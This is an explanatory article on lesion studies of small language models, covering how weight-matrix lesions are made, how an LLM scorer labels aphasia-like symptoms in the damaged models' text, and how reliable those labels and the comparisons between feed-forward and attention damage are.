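# Do lesion findings in language models generalise across prompts and model families?

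## What is a lesion study of a language model, and what would it mean for its findings to generalise?

A lesion study of a language model is an experiment in which researchers damage one part of the model, let it produce text, and record what goes wrong. A language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on text. If erasing some of these weights makes the model repeat itself, while erasing the same number elsewhere has little effect, then the first group played some part in preventing repetition. The method and much of its vocabulary come from neuropsychology, the study of how brain injury changes behaviour. Physicians have drawn this kind of conclusion from their patients since the nineteenth century.

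Findings that generalise would have practical uses. Attempts to edit a fact out of a model, or to suppress a dangerous behaviour, tend to assume that the fact or behaviour has a specific location in the model. A location that holds only for one model and twenty prompts is of little use for this. Most of the evidence so far comes from open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, which anyone can download and alter.

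### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text from left to right. The model splits its prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of perhaps two thousand numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.2-1B has 16 layers and Google's Gemma 3-1B has 26; both are small models common in this research. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

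Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as a communication channel that all parts of the model share. Because layers add to the stream, an early layer's output stays available to every later layer, so a lesion in layer 2 can disrupt what layer 12 computes. Deleting one contribution also leaves the rest of the sum in place, so a model can often still work after losing a part.

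Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the head draws from each token. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, the key matrix turns the vector of each token so far into a key, and a token gets more weight the better its key matches the query. The value matrix extracts content from each token, the head takes the weighted average of this content, and the output matrix converts the average into a vector that is added to the stream. In "The dog that chased the cats was", a head might carry forward from "dog" the fact that the subject is singular.

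The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the models at issue it has three matrices: gate (G), up (U) and down (D). Gate and up each expand the vector x into a longer list of several thousand numbers. The block passes the gate's list through a fixed curve f, multiplies the two lists entry by entry (the sign ⊙ below), and uses the down matrix to bring the product back to the original length:

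output = D ( f(Gx) ⊙ Ux )

The entries of the long list in the middle are the block's neurons, or units. When the gate's entry is near zero, the neuron's output is also near zero, whatever the up matrix produces.

### Lesions and their severity

A component, in what follows, is any part of a model that a researcher can damage separately. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, a symptom study of five small models, damaged one weight matrix W at a time by this rule:

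W′ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 with probability 1 − s

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones of the same shape as W, and s is the severity, the expected fraction of weights that the lesion sets to zero. A square matrix with 2,048 rows holds about 4.2 million weights, so a severity of 0.25 sets about 1.05 million of them to zero. The remaining weights keep their original values. Dropout, a training technique that also zeroes numbers at random, scales up the rest to keep the average signal constant. Roll and colleagues left out this scaling because it would partly offset the damage they wanted to cause.

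At full severity, some of these lesions are equivalent. In a model without added constants, erasing the gate, up or down matrix makes the feed-forward block output zero. Erasing the value matrix likewise has the same effect as erasing the output matrix. Erasing either the query or the key matrix makes every earlier token count equally. The seven lesions therefore have only three distinct effects per layer, and lesions within each group can differ in effect only at severities below 1.

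At severities below 1, however, the result depends partly on chance, because two masks of the same severity erase different weights. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, surveyed decades of simulated brain damage and list the same masking rule as one of five methods. The others are adding noise to the weights, adding noise to the activity of units, removing whole units, and shrinking every weight by a fixed factor. They point out that with every method except uniform shrinking, a researcher has to damage the network many times at each level and average the results. This takes little compute in a network of a few thousand connections. Roll and colleagues drew a single mask per condition for their main analysis and tested other masks only in side checks.

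Researchers can also lesion parts of a model other than matrices. They can zero the output of one attention head, or silence a single neuron, which amounts to cutting all its outgoing connections. Some models also have experts, which are alternative feed-forward blocks in the same layer. A small routing network activates a few of them for each token, and a researcher can remove one expert and leave the others running. Smaller units mean many more possible targets. Li and Subramani's five main models each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

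Later layers adapt during training to a component's usual output, so if that output is set to zero, they may fail simply because they never received such a value in training. The common remedy is to substitute an average. For a head or a neuron, this is its mean output over many prompts, which keeps its usual level of activity but removes anything specific to the current prompt. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments this way, and their conclusions held.

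Replacing the weights in a matrix with their average differs little from setting them to zero, because weights scatter around zero and their mean is already close to it. In Roll and colleagues' check on Gemma 3-1B, the substituted values had about 0.2% of the magnitude of the weights they replaced, so it is unsurprising that the contrast between key damage and feed-forward damage survived (a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the zeroed version, where 1 means the same direction). When they used the mean of each row or column instead, the similarity fell to about 0.4. Roll and colleagues treat a lesion as a stress test of the model and do not infer from the resulting faults what the component normally does.

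### From damage to function

Researchers inferred the functions of brain regions from damage long before language models existed. In lesion-symptom mapping, they compare brain scans and test scores from many stroke patients to find which damaged regions go with which deficits. Lesions show which regions a task requires, whereas scans of healthy brains show which regions are active during it. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) use this difference to justify lesioning a 13-billion-parameter model. They add that the location of the damage alone predicts over 60% of the variation in the severity of chronic aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) presents two opposed answers to the separate question of whether damaged models break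 down as patients do.

A single deficit after a single lesion proves little. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber identified this problem in 1955, in a discussion that Davies reconstructs in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Suppose it spares the ability to do so by touch. This is a single dissociation, and it may show only that the visual task is easier to disrupt, so that damage almost anywhere would impair it first. The same doubt applies to a lesioned model that can still repeat a word but can no longer describe a scene, because describing a scene is harder.

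Teuber wanted a second patient, with a lesion elsewhere and the reverse pattern. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone cannot explain because neither task is harder for both of them. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives a well-known case from reading. Patient KT read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that the mind has one route for stored words and another for spelling rules.

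Even a double dissociation can arise without separate parts. Two tasks may draw on one resource in different ways, so that light damage hurts the first more and heavy damage hurts the second more. Two patients with different amounts of the same damage will then show opposite patterns. This case can be recognised because the more heavily damaged patient does worse on both tasks. Davies concludes that a double dissociation can support separate parts as the best available explanation, but cannot prove that they exist.

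Neuropsychologists also assume that all healthy minds share one architecture, which lets them combine evidence from different patients. Researchers who study a single language model don't need this assumption, because they can make both lesions in copies of the same network. But the assumption may not hold across model families, meaning lines of models from different developers. Llama and Gemma have layers connected in broadly the same way, but their developers trained them on different data, starting from different random weights.

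### What small networks showed

Both of those differences matter in networks small enough to study exhaustively. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice built a network to imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients make errors of meaning, such as saying "ocean" for "river", and visual errors, such as "sandals" for "scandal". In the design described in *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), 28 letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units representing features of meaning. Another 60 "clean-up" units formed a loop with the meaning units and pulled a rough meaning towards the nearest exact one. After the network had learned 40 short words, Hinton and Shallice cut connections, removed units and added noise. Almost every lesion, regardless of location, produced both errors of meaning and visual errors at rates above chance. The mixture of errors therefore did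 not reveal the site of the damage, although damage early in the network shifted the mixture towards visual errors and later damage shifted it towards errors of meaning.

Damaging the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units gave a far more striking result. The network still got 75% of food words right, against 34% for the next best category, as if it had a special store for food words. Hinton and Shallice trained a second network that differed only in its random starting weights, and the same lesion did not produce the effect.

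Plaut and Shallice then produced a crossed deficit in a network trained on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, with more features of meaning for the concrete ones. Damage to the direct pathway from letters to meaning hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up loop hurt concrete words more. Both kinds of word used the whole network, although the usual reasoning would infer a separate module for each from this result. Because concrete words had more features, the clean-up loop helped them more and they depended on it more, while abstract words relied more on the direct pathway.

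Researchers dispute how much this undermines the older inference. *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut's 1995 paper, added that individual lesions of equal size can have quite different effects, which makes single cases risky evidence. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett, attributes apparent double dissociations to the two tails of a bell curve. If one network is damaged at random often enough, some lesions will by chance hurt one task most and others will hurt the other most. Bullinaria replied that many such results come from networks so small that a single neuron acts as a module, and that Plaut's position differs from his own more in terminology than in substance. He has a point, since Plaut and Shallice's network did have two pathways with different jobs, as the crossed deficit suggested. But it was wrong to infer from the deficit what those jobs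 were, because "concrete" and "abstract" were the experimenters' categories. Labelling part of a language model by the symptom that follows its removal carries the same risk.

The effect of a lesion can depend on the training data. Guest and colleagues rebuilt a published network that names animals and man-made objects. When they trained it on one set of items, cutting connections impaired naming about equally for both categories. When they used an earlier set from the same line of research, the same kind of damage impaired naming more for man-made objects than for animals.

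### Localisers, circuits and minimal pairs

Researchers have other ways to decide which components to damage and how to measure the result. With a functional localiser, a method borrowed from brain imaging, they compare how units respond to two kinds of input, such as sentences and lists of made-up words, and select the units whose responses differ most. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one task. To find it, researchers typically run the model on a prompt and on a slightly altered version that calls for a different answer, then swap components' activity between the two runs to see which swaps change the answer.

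A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The test is whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one, so it doesn't require judging generated text. If a lesion reverses this preference, it has damaged something involved in subject-verb agreement, or at least in handling sentences like these.

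### Four meanings of "it generalises"

A researcher who reports that a lesion finding generalises may be making any of four claims: that the same lesion causes the same symptoms on prompts outside the original study, that new prompts would lead to the selection of the same components, that damage to the same type of component would have the same effect in other model families, or that the finding holds in larger models. Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on the others.

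An invented example with two model families, Alder and Birch, shows how a finding can generalise in one sense but not another. The figures are the share of responses in which each model repeats itself after being damaged. Before the damage, all three models do so in 2% of responses.

| Erased matrix | Scene descriptions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small Alder, gate, layer 3 of 16 | 40% | 41% |
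| Small Alder, attention output, layer 9 of 16 | 31% | 58% |
| Small Birch, gate, layer 5 of 26 | 4% | 3% |
| Large Alder, gate, layer 6 of 32 | 2% | 3% |

In the small Alder model, the gate lesion has almost the same effect on both kinds of prompt, so its symptom carries over to new prompts. But the matrix whose removal causes the most repetition is the gate in layer 3 for scene descriptions and the attention output in layer 9 for questions, so the selection of components does not carry over.

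The selection can also be stable while the symptom varies. Suppose both sets of prompts point to the gate in layer 3, but disabling it makes the model repeat itself when it describes a scene and output a row of commas when it answers a question. A stable selection may also be uninformative, since the model might need the same component for every task. Li and Subramani therefore distinguish consistency, whether the same components recur across examples of a task, from specificity, whether those components differ from those of other tasks.

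The Birch row depends on what we count as the same component in two model families. Layer 5 of 26 is at about the same relative depth as layer 3 of 16, and a gate matrix has the same place in the formula in both families. Heads can't be matched this way, because the seventh head of one model shares only its number with the seventh head of another.

Erasing one matrix may do less damage in the large Alder model, which has 32 layers, than in a model with 16, and damaging several layers at once might bring the repetition back. Whether the finding holds in the larger model therefore depends on whether the researcher set out to keep constant the number of matrices erased, the fraction of the model erased, or the amount of visible harm.

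## How are symptoms in a lesioned model's text scored, and how far can the scores be trusted?

We can only say that a symptom recurs on new prompts or in another model if two readers of the same text would agree that it is there. Lesion studies produce too much text for people to read. Roll and colleagues had 112,426 responses from their damaged models, so they had another language model read them and score them against a checklist adapted from aphasia clinics.

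### The Text Aphasia Battery

The checklist is part of the Text Aphasia Battery. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted it from the Quick Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that takes 15 to 20 minutes, and dropped whatever requires hearing, sight or speech. Four subtests of five items each remain:

- Connected text: open requests such as "Tell me about your first job", to be answered in three to five sentences.
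- Word comprehension: questions such as "Which object is used for cutting?", with six options.
- Sentence comprehension: yes/no questions such as "Are witnesses questioned by police?"
- Repetition: exact copying, from "house" up to a sentence of eight words.

The lesion study used these 20 prompts, except that it replaced a request for a simple recipe with a request to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl.

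In the original 2025 battery, a program marks the last three subtests right or wrong, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores only the connected text. Gemini receives a definition and an example of nearly every symptom, plus two fully labelled transcripts, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each symptom. In the lesion study, it labelled responses from all four subtests this way, using 21 symptoms in five categories: semantic, syntactic, phonological, fluency and other. "Other" covers repetition, fixed formulas and drifting off topic. The original battery has only 19 symptoms, leaving out "target unclear" and "halting and effortful" as unsuitable for text. But the lesion study scores both, and "target unclear" is one of six symptoms it highlights as more common after feed-forward damage.

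Gemma 3-1B gave these responses when asked to describe the scene with the boy and the girl. Each lesion erased the whole matrix, and layer numbering starts at 0.

| Erased matrix | Excerpt from the response | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The girl is holding a small, blue toy." | None |
| Key, layer 12 | "The boy is pushing the girl. The boy is pushing the girl." | Perseveration |
| Up, layer 8 | "The girl is the girl. She has a thing." | Meaning unclear |
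| Gate, layer 0 | "the. the. the. the." | Stereotypies and automatisms; short and simplified utterances |

The key and gate lesions both make the model repeat itself, but the repetition is labelled differently. The checklist defines perseveration as inappropriate repetition, and a stereotypy as an overlearned word or phrase that the speaker produces with ease. Unlike a clinician listening to a patient, a scorer reading a transcript can't tell how easily the words were produced. The syntactic symptoms also overlap. The example for missing word endings, "I go to store", lacks "the", so it also fits the symptom of missing function words. Two careful scorers could easily choose different labels here.

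The checklist can also make a total collapse look slightly milder than a lesser breakdown. When Roll and colleagues erased the gate matrices of Gemma's first 13 layers together, responses shrank to an average of about one word, mostly punctuation, and 90% of them were scored as having at least one symptom. When the same number of weights were damaged at random, responses were about 27 words long, and 97% were scored as having at least one symptom.

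Scores on the right-or-wrong items can also mislead. In all five word-comprehension items the correct option comes first, so a model that copies the first option gets full marks. A model that always answers "yes" gets three of the five sentence questions right. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that undamaged Llama-2 chat models failed every repetition item because they added words to the answer ("Sure! Breakfast."). Anyone comparing model families on these items could mistake a chat style for a deficit.

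### How much of the agreement is chance?

To check Gemini's labels, Roll and colleagues had a second model score 300 of the responses. This was Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model also made by Google. The two models agreed on 93.6% of labels for ten symptoms. But most symptoms are absent from most responses, so two scorers that nearly always answered "absent" would agree most of the time even if they ignored the text.

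Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, a statistical article on rater agreement, gives the formula for two raters:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of labels that each rater marks "present", and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater marked the same share at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For Gemini and Gemma kappa was 0.455, which implies chance agreement of about 88%. Their observed agreement was 5.3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 11.7.

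The counts behind these figures are easier to grasp. Suppose that both scorers marked "present" equally often. The 3,000 labels (300 responses, ten symptoms) would then divide roughly like this:

| | Gemma: present | Gemma: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: present | 92 | 96 |
| Gemini: absent | 96 | 2,716 |

When Gemini finds a symptom, Gemma finds it too only about half the time. Nearly all of the 93.6% agreement comes from cases where neither model finds a symptom (the bottom right cell), but a lesion study depends on the cases where at least one does.

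Human experts agreed with each other on this checklist only slightly more than Gemini agreed with them. The 2025 validation covered 561 texts: 306 from AphasiaBank, an archive of speech by people with and without aphasia, and 255 from lesioned GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Five speech-language pathologists labelled the texts, but the agreement figures come from only the 82 texts that more than one of them read. With each symptom weighted by how often it occurred, kappa was 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority view.

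The agreement figures depend heavily on how the symptoms are averaged. With every symptom counted equally, the experts' figure drops to 0.061 and Gemini's rises to 0.794. Some symptoms never occurred in the 82 texts, and Gemini's never marking them counts as perfect agreement. Without those symptoms, the figures are 0.215 for the experts and 0.381 for Gemini. Roll and colleagues prefer the weighted average and conclude that Gemini is about as reliable as an expert. That conclusion is reasonable, but limited. Gemini was compared with the experts' majority view, which is steadier than a single expert's and so easier to match, and the experts themselves barely agree with one another. The model texts in the validation came from lesions of 10 to 40% severity, whereas the later study went up to 100%.

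Language models can agree reasonably well with humans when judging clinical material. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models assessed chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis and reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with a human consensus. One criterion was whether a reply validates a delusion, which is probably easier to judge from text than whether a writer has trouble finding words.

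Broader categories may also help. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, two experts sorted altered models' answers into five classes, four for human speech and one for machine breakdown, and agreed on 76% of them (kappa 0.68). A DeepSeek model matched the experts on 51%, and a classifier trained for the purpose matched them on 62%. The DeepSeek model did worst on machine breakdown, recognising only 23 of the 77 answers that the experts had put in that class. The Text Aphasia Battery has no such class, so a scorer that follows it has to describe machine breakdown in terms meant for patients.

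### Two scorers, two directions

Scorers can disagree about individual responses and still agree about which lesions cause which symptoms, if their errors cancel out. Roll and colleagues tested this on a sample balanced across models, severities and depths. They calculated a symptom profile for each type of lesion, which lists how often each symptom appears after it, and measured the Euclidean distance between profiles in percentage points. The distance between key lesions and feed-forward lesions was 9.16 points with Gemini's labels and 9.86 with Gemma's.

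The two scorers give matching distances between the profiles but differ on which symptoms are more common in which profile. Subtracting one profile from the other gives one difference per symptom, and the two scorers' lists of differences had a cosine of −0.38, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 exactly opposite patterns. The symptoms that Gemini marked more often after feed-forward damage tended to be ones that Gemma marked less often.

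Roll and colleagues take this as support for a coarse difference between components, but leave the individual symptoms open. The support is weak because a distance can't be negative, so two sets of noisy labels would also produce positive distances. In a separate check with Gemma as the scorer, drawing a new random mask for the same component moved its profile by 13.5 points on average, while switching between key and feed-forward lesions moved it by 17.3, so changing the component had a larger effect than changing the mask, but not by much.

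Alibaba's Qwen was the only scorer from outside Google. On 500 responses, its agreement with Gemini was barely better than chance (weighted kappa 0.026). Roll and colleagues didn't compare Qwen with the experts, so we can't tell from this figure which model was wrong. But we can't assume that another capable model would report the same symptom rates for the same text.

### How decoding creates symptoms

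A symptom also depends on how the next token is picked from the model's probabilities. Roll and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This makes results reproducible, but it also makes loops more common. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more likely, and greedy decoding never picks a less likely token that would break the loop.

Undamaged models also show these symptoms. In Roll and colleagues' connected-text responses, symptoms in the "other" category averaged 32.3% before any lesion and 33.4% after. The second figure averages over every layer and severity, so it hides the effects of some drastic lesions, but the damage can't explain most of the repetition and drift in the damaged models' text. A fair comparison has to subtract the intact model's symptom rate. When Roll and colleagues did so, the contrast between feed-forward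 and attention damage hardly changed.

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, and is the usual way to stop a model from looping. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes using one because undamaged GPT-2 and Pythia models looped when asked for the story of Cinderella. No single setting suits all four subtests, and the researchers had to switch the penalty off for the short-answer items, where it would make a model less likely to produce the words it is supposed to repeat.

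With sampling, the program draws the next token at random, favouring the more probable ones. Roll and colleagues tried sampling together with a repetition penalty on Gemma 3-1B, lesioning the key, gate and up matrices in five layers at severities of 75 and 100%. The gate and up profiles had cosine similarities of 0.68 and 0.67 with their profiles under greedy decoding, but the key profile had only 0.07. Key damage had produced many repetition loops under greedy decoding, and the key profile changed so much because the new settings reduced them. It is unclear whether sampling or the penalty had the larger effect, because both changed at once.

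A wider check covered 25 combinations of penalty and temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Gate lesions led to more off-topic responses than key lesions in 24 combinations and to the same number in the other. Gate damage caused repetition loops mainly at low temperatures without a penalty, and caused none at a temperature of 0.7 with a penalty of 1.2. So the finding that gate damage makes Gemma drift off topic more than key damage does holds across these decoding settings, while the looping depends on them. However, "off topic" is one of the labels on which Qwen and Gemini agreed least.

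### Measuring without a scorer

One way to address these doubts is to measure the text without a scorer. Roll and colleagues computed ten features directly from the text, such as the share of distinct words, the share of characters that are letters, and how much of the prompt's content recurs in the response. They expressed each feature in standard deviations and measured the distance between feed-forward and attention lesions. The distance was 0.295 across all severities (p < .0003) and 0.741 when the lesion erased the whole matrix (p = .002), both larger than would be likely by chance.

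The underlying differences are small. For example, the share of distinct words was 1.9 percentage points lower after feed-forward damage. At partial severities, the choice of mask also matters almost as much as the choice of component. In a check on Gemma at 75% severity, key and feed-forward lesions were 2.51 units apart, while two masks for the same component were 2.42 units apart. The result at 100% severity is the most convincing because full erasure involves no random mask. It shows that the two kinds of damage leave different text, but not that either makes meaning unclear. No count of this kind would flag "She has a thing", because its words are ordinary and distinct.

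The other option is to keep Gemini but drop the symptoms that it and the experts label least reliably. The profile distance between feed-forward and attention lesions was 3.73 points with all 21 symptoms and 3.50 with the 12 whose kappa exceeded 0.30 in the expert validation. A second filter, which Roll and colleagues call stricter, kept 11 symptoms and cut the distance to 1.54 points (p = .052).

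The second filter uses Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "present" labels. This estimate never exceeds one half, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, and is close to zero for rare symptoms. The table of 3,000 labels above has a kappa of 0.455 but an AC1 of 0.93. Values of the two statistics can't be compared, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes, so a threshold of 0.65 on one is not necessarily stricter than 0.30 on the other.

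The filters select different symptoms. Of the six that Roll and colleagues highlight as more common after feed-forward damage, the kappa filter keeps five and the AC1 filter only two. One of the six has a kappa of 0.115 and an AC1 of 0.793, so it fails the kappa filter but passes the AC1 filter. Because the AC1 filter removes most of the symptoms that produced the distance, we would expect the distance to shrink, and the borderline p-value is less damaging than it looks. Yet the symptoms that remain are those on which scorers agree most often, and they differ little between the components.

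There is therefore some evidence, independent of any scorer, for the broad claim that feed-forward and attention damage affect text differently. Claims about individual symptoms, such as the claim that feed-forward damage makes meaning unclear, still depend on Gemini's labels. Using the same scorer for every model family doesn't remove this problem. If Gemini labels broken text "off topic" too readily, Llama and Gemma will appear to share that symptom whether or not they do.

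## Do lesions to different components cause different symptoms, or only different amounts of damage?

Suppose one lesion makes a model's answers vague and another leaves them almost normal. The two components may do different jobs, or the first lesion may just do more damage. If the lesions differ only in the amount of damage, the researcher has learned which component matters more, but not what either one does.

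Roll and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in five models with about 1 billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families (OLMo is an open line from the Allen Institute for AI). They lesioned each of the seven matrices in turn, layer by layer, at severities of 25, 50, 75 and 100%. This produced the 112,426 scored responses, some of them repeats of the same prompt under the same lesion. After removing the repeats, they averaged the symptom labels within each of 2,528 lesion conditions, where a condition is one matrix in one layer of one model at one severity. They then grouped the conditions into 360 strata, so that lesions in the same stratum shared a model, layer and severity and differed only in the matrix.

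### Profile distance

The distance between two symptom profiles a and b is the square root of the summed squared differences:

d = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … )

For example, with only three symptoms, one lesion might cause them in 10, 20 and 5% of responses, and another in 13, 22 and 4%. The differences are 3, 2 and −1 points, so the distance between the lesions is √14, or about 3.7 points.

Roll and colleagues found almost exactly this distance between feed-forward and attention damage. In each of 360 strata, they subtracted the average attention profile from the average feed-forward profile. They then averaged these differences across strata and calculated the length of the resulting vector, which was 3.73 points (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66). For full erasure alone, the length was 8.05 points. Symptom burden hardly differed. Responses averaged 1.350 symptoms after attention damage and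 1.445 after feed-forward damage, a difference of about one symptom in every ten responses.

The interval is weaker evidence than it seems, because a distance can't be negative and so the interval could never have reached zero. In a more informative permutation test, Roll and colleagues shuffled the names of the matrices within each stratum and recalculated the distance. The shuffled distances were almost never as large as the real one (p = .0002), so the two kinds of lesion do differ on these prompts with this scorer. The average is small partly because lesions beyond about 70% of the way through a model count as much as lesions to the first layer, even though they had almost no effect on any symptom.

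### Which symptoms move

These are the eight largest differences. The last column is a p-value adjusted for testing 21 symptoms.

| Symptom | Feed-forward minus attention (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 2.72 | 1.55 to 3.95 | .002 |
| Off topic | 1.36 | 0.10 to 2.69 | .151 |
| Stereotypies and automatisms | 1.05 | 0.07 to 2.06 | .163 |
| False starts | 0.98 | 0.53 to 1.45 | .002 |
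| Perseveration | 0.86 | −0.39 to 2.08 | .285 |
| Short and simplified utterances | 0.79 | 0.16 to 1.43 | .092 |
| Target unclear | 0.71 | −0.02 to 1.48 | .166 |
| Neologisms (invented words) | 0.52 | −0.06 to 1.13 | .197 |

Unclear meaning contributes more than half of the squared distance. Apart from it, only false starts clearly differ from chance, and they are not among the six symptoms that Roll and colleagues highlight. Unclear meaning is one of those six, and the other five are each uncertain.

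All eight differences are also in the same direction. Together they account for about 97% of the squared distance, so attention damage can't raise any remaining symptom by more than about 0.7 points over feed-forward damage. The averages therefore don't show the crossed pattern that Teuber wanted. On this evidence alone, feed-forward lesions could just be somewhat more harmful.

A crossed pattern, or double dissociation, would be stronger evidence, but only if each symptom becomes more common as damage increases. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, an article on perception experiments, proves that a double dissociation rules out a single common source if both measures move steadily in one direction as that source grows. In lesion studies, that source would be the amount of damage.

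Damage to one location can cause different kinds of error depending on its severity. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images and has a 13-billion-weight language component, to name pictures while they added random noise to one layer at a time. As they increased the noise in the last ten layers, the model went from correct names to errors of meaning (such as "corn" for peas) and then to invented words. Across all layers, failures to respond peaked at intermediate damage and then declined as invented words became more common. Even a crossed pattern, in which lesions to two components each cause a different symptom, might therefore come from unequal damage.

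### How large is the contrast?

Roll and colleagues removed differences in burden by subtracting each profile's average over the 21 symptoms from that profile. The distance between profiles fell only from 3.73 to 3.21 points, so a uniform rise in all symptoms can't explain most of it. But extra damage may raise some symptoms more than others. If one lesion raises three symptoms by 5, 10 and 1 points, and a stronger lesion of the same kind raises them by 10, 20 and 2, their profiles are 11.2 points apart before the adjustment and 6.4 after it, although the lesions differ only in strength.

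Their calibration raises the same doubt. Moving from one severity to the next, say from 50 to 75%, typically shifts a profile by 3.68 points, about as much as the contrast between feed-forward and attention damage. We would expect this if a feed-forward lesion acted like an attention lesion one step more severe. Comparing the directions of the two shifts, and not just their sizes, could settle the question. If both raise the same symptoms in the same proportions, feed-forward and attention lesions differ only in the amount of damage they cause.

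There are 35 ways to divide seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four. The division into feed-forward and attention matrices gives the largest distance. Separating query, key and value from the rest gives the next largest, at 3.27 points, and the median of the other divisions is 1.16. This lead is weaker evidence that the model's anatomy matters than it looks, because the feed-forward division has an advantage in a quarter of the strata regardless of the symptoms. At full severity the seven lesions have only three distinct effects, and this division is the only one of the 35 that never separates two lesions with the same effect.

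The contrast also helps little in identifying a single lesion. Roll and colleagues trained a classifier to tell feed-forward from attention damage, and its balanced accuracy was 57% on a severity left out of training, where guessing gives 50%.

### Does depth matter more than the type of matrix?

Roll and colleagues also traced how each symptom varied with layer depth, using lesions of 75% severity or more. The curves for symptoms in the same category correlated at 0.521 on average, compared with 0.226 for symptoms in different categories (p = .0004). Missing word endings, missing function words and shortened utterances peaked in the earliest layers, and several semantic symptoms peaked in the first half. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked later, at about 60% of the model's depth.

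If this finding holds, it is better evidence for different kinds of damage than the contrast between matrices, because different symptoms peak in different places. But I would not rely on it heavily, because each curve is stretched to run from its own minimum to its own maximum, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.3% looks like a rise from 10 to 30%. Phonological symptoms appear in only 0.2% of the damaged models' responses on average, and syntactic ones in 1.1%. The similarity within categories may also come partly from the checklist, whose syntactic symptoms overlap. Agreement was strongest in the "other" category (0.971), which includes repetition and drift, and weakest for fluency (0.295), where it was only slightly higher than the agreement between categories.

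Yang and colleagues found a different order, with errors of meaning coming mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29 of 40, and invented words from damage to about layer 28 onwards. Roll and colleagues found invented words concentrated in the first half of their models. In both studies, early damage was worse. Averaged over all noise settings, LLaVA named 20.2% of pictures correctly after damage to its first layer and 71.9% after damage to its last.

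The difference in order could come from the task, the models or the method of damage. One group erased weights while the other added noise, and Guest and colleagues discuss a network in which removing connections and adding noise to weights led to different deficits. The finding common to both studies is a gradient of harm, which concerns the amount of damage rather than the type of symptom.

### Matching the damage

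A fair comparison requires lesions that do equal harm, and equal severity does not ensure this. In the first 13 layers of Gemma 3-1B, the gate matrices hold 103.5 million weights and the key matrices only 3.8 million, so a gate lesion erases about 27 times as many weights as a key lesion of the same severity. In Roll and colleagues' small tests, feed-forward lesions also moved the model's hidden state, the vector that passes between layers, about twice as far as key lesions did in Gemma and about ten times as far in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) addresses a similar problem and recommends varying the dose and comparing lesions that leave the model equally good at predicting text. Roll and colleagues varied the dose throughout and tried several kinds of matching, from loose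 to fairly strict.

**Matched random lesions.** The loosest control erases the same number of weights at random. Erasing all the key matrices in Gemma's first 13 layers cut responses from about 27 words to 2.9, while random lesions of the same size left them at about 27. The number of erased weights therefore can't explain the difference, but the amount of functional damage still could, because wiping out whole matrices can be far more disruptive than thinning out many. When Gemma 4 rescored these responses, it found repetition loops in only two of the 20 responses after the key lesion and in none after the random lesions.

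Comparing lesions of equal size can also mislead when the random lesion does more damage than the selected one. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing selected layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B harmed its text prediction less than removing the same number at random.

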